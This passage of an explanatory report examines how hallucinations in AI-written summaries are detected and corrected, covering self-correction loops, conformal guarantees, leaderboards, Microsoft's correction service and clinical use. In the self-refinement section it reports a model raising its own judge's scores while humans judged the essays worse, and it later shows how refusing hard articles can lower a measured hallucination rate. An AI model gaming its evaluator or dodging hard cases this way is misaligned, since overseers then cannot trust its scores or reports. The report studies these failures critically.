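| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

DeepSeek caught 84% of the planted changes when the surrounding text was unchanged, but only 22% when that text had changed too. If 60% of rewrites were clean and the checker wrongly flagged 10% of those, the faulty share of accepted summaries would be 11% at the higher detection rate and 37% at the lower one.

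Giving the judges a checklist that included qualifications, frequency and certainty nearly solved the problem for three of them. Kaliutau didn't test how many sound paraphrases a judge rejects because of the checklist, which we would need to know to estimate $f$. The judges also assessed whole passages, and surrounding text may affect a checker less if it assesses one claim at a time.

Over several rounds of correction, a model can raise its judge's scores without improving the text, even with no training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays five times in response to its own scores and comments. Its scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays had got worse by the last round. The problem was milder with GPT-4. It may also be milder with summaries, because faithfulness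 is much better defined than essay quality. When the same model scored the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This probably holds for summaries too, so a final check in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution.

### Revision without a filter

Some loops have no checker that can stop them, and simply ask the model to revise its answer again and again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe one round of this with two rates. Let $k$ be the chance that the model keeps a right answer right, and $q$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If accuracy before the round is $A$, accuracy afterwards is

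$$A' = A\,k + (1 - A)\,q$$

Accuracy stops changing when $A' = A$. Solving for $A$ gives the level at which it settles:

$$A^* = \frac{q}{1 - k + q}$$

The starting accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. A model gets worse with each round if it starts above the level and better if it starts below it.

GPT-4 Turbo, for example, answered 93.6% of a set of school maths problems correctly. When it revised its answers, it kept 96.8% of the right ones and corrected 23.9% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, it corrected 1.5 answers and spoiled 3.0, so accuracy fell to 92.1%. Further rounds at the same rates would lower accuracy towards 0.239/(0.032 + 0.239), or about 88%. Llama 3 8B started at 71.0%, kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, so repeated revision would raise its accuracy to about 84%. Revision hurt the stronger model mainly because it had more right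 answers to spoil.

A prompt that told Llama to look for mistakes raised its repair rate slightly, to 47.9%, but lowered the share of right answers it kept to 77.7%. At those rates, its accuracy would settle at 68%, below where it started. George and Stuhlmüller's "VERY harsh" prompt probably failed for the same reason.

For summaries, the equivalent rates are the share of unsupported sentences that a revision repairs and the share of supported sentences that it spoils. If 6% of sentences are unsupported and each round repairs 30% of those while spoiling 1% of the others, the unsupported share settles at about 3%. If each round spoils 2%, the share settles at just over 6%, so the loop doesn't reduce it. Because most sentences are already supported, a small rate of damage can cancel out a large rate of repair, which is a good argument for minimal edits.

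The settling level depends on the rates staying constant. In a follow-up paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), the same team used the first round's rates to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close for eight older models. But errors that survive several rounds are probably harder to repair than those that disappear first. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that when a model kept revising its own answers, they stopped improving after the first pass.

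### Guarantees from labelled documents

*Conformal* methods can give a real guarantee without assuming anything about how good the checker is. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied them to text from language models. The method deletes doubtful claims, and uses labelled examples to decide how doubtful a claim has to be:

1. Collect $n$ documents with generated summaries. Split each summary into claims, have a checker score each claim, and have people label which claims are supported.
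2. For each summary, note the highest score of any unsupported claim. A threshold at this score would have removed every error in that summary.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest. For a target error rate $\alpha$, take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
4. In the summary of a new document, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

The guarantee is that

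$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose a hospital has 19 labelled summaries and wants a guarantee of 90%. Then $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil$ is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 19 scores, say 0.82. If a new summary comes from the same source as the others, its highest unsupported score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold and the deletion removes every error, so the probability of removing every error is at least 90%. The same argument shows that a target of 95% needs at least 19 labelled documents and a target of 99% needs at least 99.

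The proof holds for any scores, even random ones. But a bad checker makes the loop delete more supported claims, because it gives unsupported claims high scores, which raises the threshold. For example, if "neither party can govern alone" scored 0.74 in a summary of the New Zealand report, the hospital's threshold would delete it even though the report supports it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, with no source document. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from roughly a quarter to about 80%, but about half of the claims were lost. For everyday questions, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with about a quarter of the claims lost.

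The proof requires the documents to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the new document could equally have been any of the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when this condition fails. When they set the threshold on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by another model, the share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target. It fell far below when they replaced a quarter of the test claims with plausible falsehoods. Adding similar falsehoods to the labelled data restored the guarantee, but many more outputs were empty, and the usual measure counts an empty output as correct because it contains no errors.

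The guarantee is also only an average across documents. A 90% guarantee could mean 99% for short news items and 81% for long reports, if the two are equally common. It also averages over the possible sets of labelled documents used to set the threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half and set the threshold on one half, the result on the other half varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

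The labelled summaries have to be final outputs of the correction loop, because rewriting changes how well the scores separate supported claims from unsupported ones. If the rewriter has learned to phrase errors in ways that the checker scores highly, those errors will appear in the labelled summaries and the threshold will rise to match. The loop must stay the same after the threshold is set, and nothing may rewrite the summary after the low-scoring claims are deleted. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 merge the remaining claims into readable text, and the guarantee covers that text only if the merging adds nothing.

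### Flags instead of deletions

Deleting half of a medical summary is not a safe way to make it faithful. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use the same kind of calibration to mark doubtful sentences for a doctor to review. The aim is to limit the share of summaries that contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. With $n$ labelled summaries, of which $m$ contain such a sentence at a given threshold, the method picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

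$$\frac{m + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 350 labelled summaries and a target of 15%, $m$ can be at most 51.

On five medical datasets, 6 to 13% of new summaries had an unflagged error, within the target of 15%. The system flagged 8 to 24% of sentences and caught 83 to 95% of the unsupported ones. A method that rejected whole summaries to reach the same target would have thrown out 28 to 84% of them. Bedi and colleagues also tried a weak checker, Qwen3.5-4B, on two datasets. On both, the system could reach the target only by flagging every sentence, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless in practice.

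The guarantee holds only relative to the labels, which GPT-5 provided. The checker was the smaller GPT-5-mini, which may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5. When Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched the checker's mistakes, the share of summaries with an unflagged error rose to 16–17% on two datasets and 27% on a third. Against doctors' labels on 46 documents, the system flagged 73 of 83 unsupported sentences, which is reassuring, though many of those documents had also been used to set the threshold.

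Calibration can also control omissions. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) score each sentence of the source document for importance and keep those above a threshold. They use 100 labelled documents to set the threshold so that the summary retains a chosen share of the important sentences with a chosen probability. The summary is also unlikely to contain hallucinations, because its sentences are copied from the source. They suggest having a language model polish the extracted sentences, but neither benefit is guaranteed after that.

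### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. In their formal setting, the truth is a computable function that gives the right output for every input, and a model hallucinates whenever it disagrees with that function. The proof is a diagonal argument. Roughly, they list all possible models and construct a function that differs from the first model on one input, from the second on another, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that models can't fully correct themselves and will always need outside help.

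The theorem shows that no model can get every possible task right, but a model can still get some tasks right every time. For example, a program that summarises a document by printing its first sentence in quotation marks never adds unsupported content, because the summary's only claim is that the document contains those words.

A longer summary made of exact quotations works in the same way. A simple text search will catch any quotation that the document doesn't contain, so $r = 1$ and the faulty share among accepted summaries is zero. This is the only kind of summary for which finding no hallucinations proves that there are none.

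Confirming by text search that a quotation is exact proves rather little, because the quotation can still mislead if the summary omits a nearby qualification such as "in mice". A text search is not enough to check claims that are not quotations, and no known checker for ordinary language has $r = 1$.

Even where some hallucination is unavoidable, it may be rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues this in reply to the impossibility proofs. Those proofs hold even if a model fails on only one input in a billion, which would make no practical difference to summaries.

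### No errors in 37 cases

At the other extreme, Wood and Forbes (2024), in *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, report finding no errors when they tested their system, Acurai, on 37 cases in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had contradicted its source. Acurai rewrites the question and the source passages before the model sees them. It puts things the model might confuse, such as calcium and magnesium, into separate queries, each with its own list of facts.

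If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this result a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no errors in 37 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 8%, or one answer in twelve, at 95% confidence. Wood and Forbes report a similar range, with success rates from 91 to 100%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, they would have needed about 300 cases without an error, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

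The bound also assumes that the graders noticed every error. Wood and Forbes, who work for the company behind Acurai, graded the answers themselves by comparing them with the sources. If a grader catches only a share $r$ of errors, the bound becomes $3/(rn)$, which is nearly 12% for $r = 0.7$.

The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. All 37 were answers that annotators had marked as contradicting the source, so the test didn't cover unsupported additions that don't contradict it. Because the cases were chosen from questions the models had already failed once, some of the new answers would probably have been right without Acurai, and the paper describes no control in which the models tried again without it. At least one of the original answers was also mislabeled. Wood and Forbes point out that an annotator had marked "late 18th century" as a contradiction of "late 1700s".

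### Perfect faithfulness and truth

Even a loop that removed all unsupported content could guarantee true summaries only for documents that contain no false statements.

Wood and Forbes found source passages with wrong information in their test data. One begins "No state minimum wage law" but later states that 29 states have a minimum wage above the federal one. They read the first statement as being about the whole country. On that reading, the two statements can't both be true, but a summary could repeat either and still be faithful to the source. Wood and Forbes accept that their result applies only when the sources are correct.

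A better checker can't solve this if it sees only the news report and the summary. If the special votes in the New Zealand election had left National with 49 seats instead of 48, the earlier report would have been the same. The checker would have identical inputs in both cases, so it would have no basis for accepting "National won 49 seats" in one and rejecting it in the other.

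## Correction and remaining errors in systems in use

The reliability of a corrected summary depends partly on how often the model makes mistakes before correction. For released models, the main public figures come from two leaderboards, and they differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro failed about 14% of the time on one and 31% on the other.

### Two public tests

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. It instructs the models not to make inferences or use outside knowledge. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination.

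FACTS Grounding is broader. Google DeepMind (2025) launched the current version with Kaggle, a data science platform, which runs the evaluations and keeps some of the prompts private. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model gets a document, an instruction to use only that document, and a request, which may be for a summary, an answer to a question or a rewrite. Two model judges each pass or fail the whole response, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

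| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Longest documents | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Checker | HHEM | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Refusals | Left out | Count as failures |
| Gemini 3 Pro, failure rate | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 38.2% |
| Best model | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 25.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

All these figures are from late 2025, so they describe an earlier generation of models. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter, reports that by March 2026 GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on FACTS Grounding, at 23.8%.

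Newer and more capable models weren't reliably more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS, and GPT-5.1 failed 50% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. On Vectara's test, a small, cheap model came first, and several well-known reasoning models failed more than 10% of the time. This may be because reasoning models draw more inferences, which Vectara's prompt forbids, but that is a guess.

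### Why the rates differ

The documents matter a great deal. Vectara's earlier leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and hallucination rates were much higher on the new set, even though many of the models were the same. The new articles are longer, and about half are difficult. One example is a passage from a technical manual about which pins on a chip control how it starts up. (Vectara also changed the prompt, so the articles may not account for the whole rise.)

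Rates also rose with article length. This could be partly because the prompt allows a summary up to a fifth as long as the article, and a longer summary has more sentences that could contain an error.

Refusals can also lower a model's hallucination rate on Vectara's test. Suppose a model would make 3 errors on 95 ordinary articles and 2 or 3 more on the 5 hardest. If it summarises all 100, its rate is 5 or 6%. If it refuses the 5 hardest, its rate drops to 3.2%. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised and limits its main ranking to models that summarised at least 95%, but the model in this example would still qualify.

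FACTS counts refusals and answers too vague to be useful as failures. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". The document may support every word of that answer. Without this rule, a correction loop that deletes everything doubtful could get an excellent score.

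### The same responses with different judges

The choice of judge makes at least as much difference as any of this. Cheng and colleagues tested several candidate judges on 320 responses, of which people had already accepted 252 and rejected 68. They report precision and recall, from which one can work out the counts. The original version of FACTS Grounding used the first three judges in this table, shown here with its original prompt, and the current version uses the last two.

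| Judge | Faulty responses caught, of 68 | Sound responses wrongly failed, of 252 | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The three old judges would have given these responses an average score of 86%, and the two new ones would give them 70%. The human raters passed 79% of them. Replacing the judges therefore lowers the score for the same responses by 16 points, from about 7 points too high to about 8 points too low.

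The new judges are still an improvement, because they catch far more of the faulty responses. But they also failed 22% of the sound responses on average, so a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78% if those error rates held for it. GPT-5.2 scored 76%, which is close to that limit.

GPT-5.2's score doesn't show that it is nearly perfect, though, because the judges also passed an average of 42% of the faulty responses. At the same error rates, a model with no sound responses would score 42%, yet OpenAI's o3 scored 36%. Either many of o3's answers failed for being unhelpful, or the judges' error rates vary from one model to another. In both cases, there is no simple way to convert a FACTS score into a true rate of unsupported content.

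The choice of judges could also favour certain models. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two developers because models tend to favour their own output. But the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, were also among the models evaluated, and three Gemini models and GPT-5 took the top four places. These four may be the best at this task, and a judge from a third developer would help to show whether they are.

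Vectara's test has a similar weakness. With 7,700 articles, the sampling error on a rate of 3.3% is only about 0.4 percentage points either way. But a larger sample doesn't lower the error rate of HHEM, the detector. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries, a flawless model would have a measured hallucination rate of 3%, and the best models' scores would mostly reflect HHEM's errors.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara researchers, proposed a judge that uses human-labelled examples. This judge agreed with people more often than HHEM did, but the newer leaderboard still uses HHEM alone, perhaps because labelling summaries of 7,700 articles would cost too much. Vectara also sells HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination is common and that HHEM is the way to measure it.

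A strong model from late 2025 probably made at least one unsupported claim in roughly one in ten to one in three long responses. The rankings are much less informative, particularly for models a few points apart.

### Microsoft's correction option

Some companies sell correction as a service that developers can add to an application. Microsoft announced one in September 2024 as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a set of filters for AI output. It extends *groundedness detection*, which Microsoft had introduced that March to find text that the source documents don't support. katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, a post on a Microsoft blog, gives the procedure:

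1. A detector scans the output and marks the unsupported segments. The developer can also ask for an explanation of each one.
2. Each unsupported sentence triggers a new request to the generative model, which compares the sentence with the source.
3. If nothing in the sentence relates to the source, the system may delete it. Otherwise the model rewrites it to match the source.
4. The user sees the corrected text and never sees the original.

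This correction loop runs once and doesn't check the rewrite, so if the rewriter makes a new mistake, as it did with the New Zealand election, the user will see it.

The rule for deletion is also a bit odd. It depends on whether the sentence relates to the source, but it should depend on whether the source has anything to replace the error with. Suppose a doctor's note mentions a new drug but not how the patient reacted, and the summary adds that the patient tolerated it well. The model would try to rewrite this sentence because it relates to the note, but the safe repair is to delete the claim because the note has nothing to replace it with.

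Microsoft's official documentation, *Groundedness detection*, gives four examples of corrections. In one, a summary dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065, and the service changes this to 1066, the date in the source. The other three also involve one short sentence that contradicts another. These are about the easiest errors to correct, because the source contains the replacement and no other sentence that could be mistaken for it.

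Even so, one of the four is slightly wrong because it omits a date. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%," and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number is now right, but without the date, the answer presents a July 2024 rate as current. This is the same kind of error as leaving "in mice" out of a summary of a mouse study. Microsoft advises developers in finance to use the most recent sources, which would make this problem less likely, but keeping the date would have been a better fix.

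The launch post makes large claims for the feature. It says that worries about hallucination have held back AI in fields such as medicine, and that correction "helps to unblock these applications". Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a setup guide from the same autumn, describes the service as ensuring that the text agrees with its references. Microsoft was more careful elsewhere. As The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported, the company stressed that the tool brings output closer to the source documents but doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. (The same article mentions a similar Google feature in Vertex AI, which uses Google Search.)

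Neither the launch post nor the documentation gives an error rate for detection or correction, and neither cites an independent test, so a developer can't tell from them how many unsupported sentences the service misses or how many supported ones it changes. According to the documentation, Microsoft has optimised the service only for English.

Correction was still available in May 2026, but Microsoft still listed it as a preview, 20 months after launch. Parts of the service seem to have aged. To get explanations, Microsoft required customers to connect their own copy of GPT-4 Turbo, in a version from November 2023. (The guide might be out of date, of course.)

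Vectara also sells a correction service, the Vectara Hallucination Corrector. The leaderboard announcement recommends it to customers and describes it as a standard part of the company's programming interface, but gives no results for it. The leaderboard would be a convenient place to test it, using the same articles and models with and without correction. The test would need a detector other than HHEM, because a corrector and detector from the same company may well miss the same errors.

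### Extra calls and delay

Microsoft's procedure makes a new request to the model for each sentence the detector flags. A leading checker on LLM-AggreFact would flag about 21% of sentences when 6% are unsupported. At that rate, about 70% of five-sentence summaries would have at least one flagged sentence. Rewriting would take an average of about one extra request per five-sentence summary and about four per twenty-sentence summary, not counting detection.

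Each request is small if it includes only the relevant passage. It becomes expensive if the model has to read the whole document every time. Take a document of 32,000 tokens and a summary of ten sentences, with a loop that checks each sentence separately, rewrites the summary and checks it again:

| Step | Times the model reads the document |
|---|---|
| Draft | 1 |
| Check ten sentences | 10 |
| Rewrite | 1 |
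| Check ten sentences again | 10 |
| **Total** | **22** |

That comes to about 700,000 tokens of input, compared with 32,000 for the draft alone. Storing the processed document between calls can greatly reduce the computation. Checking all ten sentences in one call would reduce the total to four readings. But in George and Stuhlmüller's experiment, ChatGPT lost most of its improvement in detection when it checked every claim in a single prompt.

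Microsoft warned in 2024 that explanations add processing time and carry an extra charge, but it gave no amounts. Its current documentation recommends the faster mode, which leaves explanations out, for real-time applications. Leaving them out could reduce quality, since removing the critique in Wan and colleagues' experiments hurt the final summaries more than removing the detector did. If Microsoft's rewriter uses the explanations, a live chatbot running in the faster mode would get a weaker form of correction.

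Correction also delays the text for a reason unrelated to the number of calls. Chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing it. To keep users from ever seeing an unsupported sentence, the application has to hold back each sentence until the detector has passed it or the model has rewritten it.

### Correction in medicine

Correcting medical summaries is hard because deleting a true statement can do as much harm as adding a false one. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that penicillin once gave them a rash, and the draft summary lists a penicillin allergy. A strict checker would flag this, since a rash isn't always an allergy and nobody said "allergy". Changing the entry to "reports a rash after penicillin" would be a good correction. Deleting it would make the summary more faithful by most measures but more dangerous, because the next doctor would have no warning of the reaction.

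Microsoft's service has a medical setting that, according to the documentation, adjusts the detector's sensitivity and how the service makes corrections. In the example, a summary gives the patient's name as Kevin when the source gives it as Jane, and the service changes Kevin to Jane.

Correcting the name is right if the model made it up. But a wrong name can also mean that the application has attached the wrong patient's record, which makes every other fact in the record suspect. The name is the clearest sign of this error, and if the service changes it before anyone sees it, the summary looks fine. It would be safer to stop and alert someone. A developer could do that, because Microsoft returns the corrected text in a separate field and the application still has the original.

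The launch post gives no clinical evidence for its claim about medicine, and the research is not very encouraging so far. In Seethakantha and colleagues' study, discharge summaries still had roughly one error each after correction with the better of two detectors. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the summaries. A stronger model would probably do better, but hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers may well use small ones.

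### What people still have to check

Microsoft suggests that correction can reduce the time people spend on manual review. It may reduce the time they spend fixing errors, but it reduces reading time only if they can safely skip some of the text, which depends on how good the detector is.

The FACTS judges' results give an idea of what would happen if people read only the responses a detector flagged. With GPT-5 as the detector, reviewers would read 115 of the 320 responses and find faults in 46 of them but none in the other 69. Of the 205 unread responses, 22 (about 11%) would be faulty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewers would read only 75 responses, and 14% of the unread ones would be faulty. Highlighting individual sentences instead of flagging whole responses would save more time.

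Bedi and colleagues' CARE system flags sentences, but by GPT-5's labels it left an error unflagged in 6 to 13% of medical summaries. At that rate, a doctor who signed 30 summaries a day after reading only the flagged sentences would approve about two to four that contained an unsupported statement. Some of these statements would be trivial, but others might not be, and the flags don't help the doctor tell which.

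Flags like these also don't help with omissions, because if a summary leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to highlight. To find the omission, the doctor has to go back to the notes or remember the consultation. Doctors can realistically rely on memory an hour after a consultation, but much less so for a discharge summary that covers two weeks and several departments.

Automatic correction makes it harder for a doctor reviewing a summary to know which sentences to check. The doctor can compare a flagged sentence with the notes, but a sentence that the system rewrote without marking it looks like any other. Rewriting sometimes introduces new errors, so the rewritten sentences are among those most worth checking. An application could mark them and show the original wording alongside.
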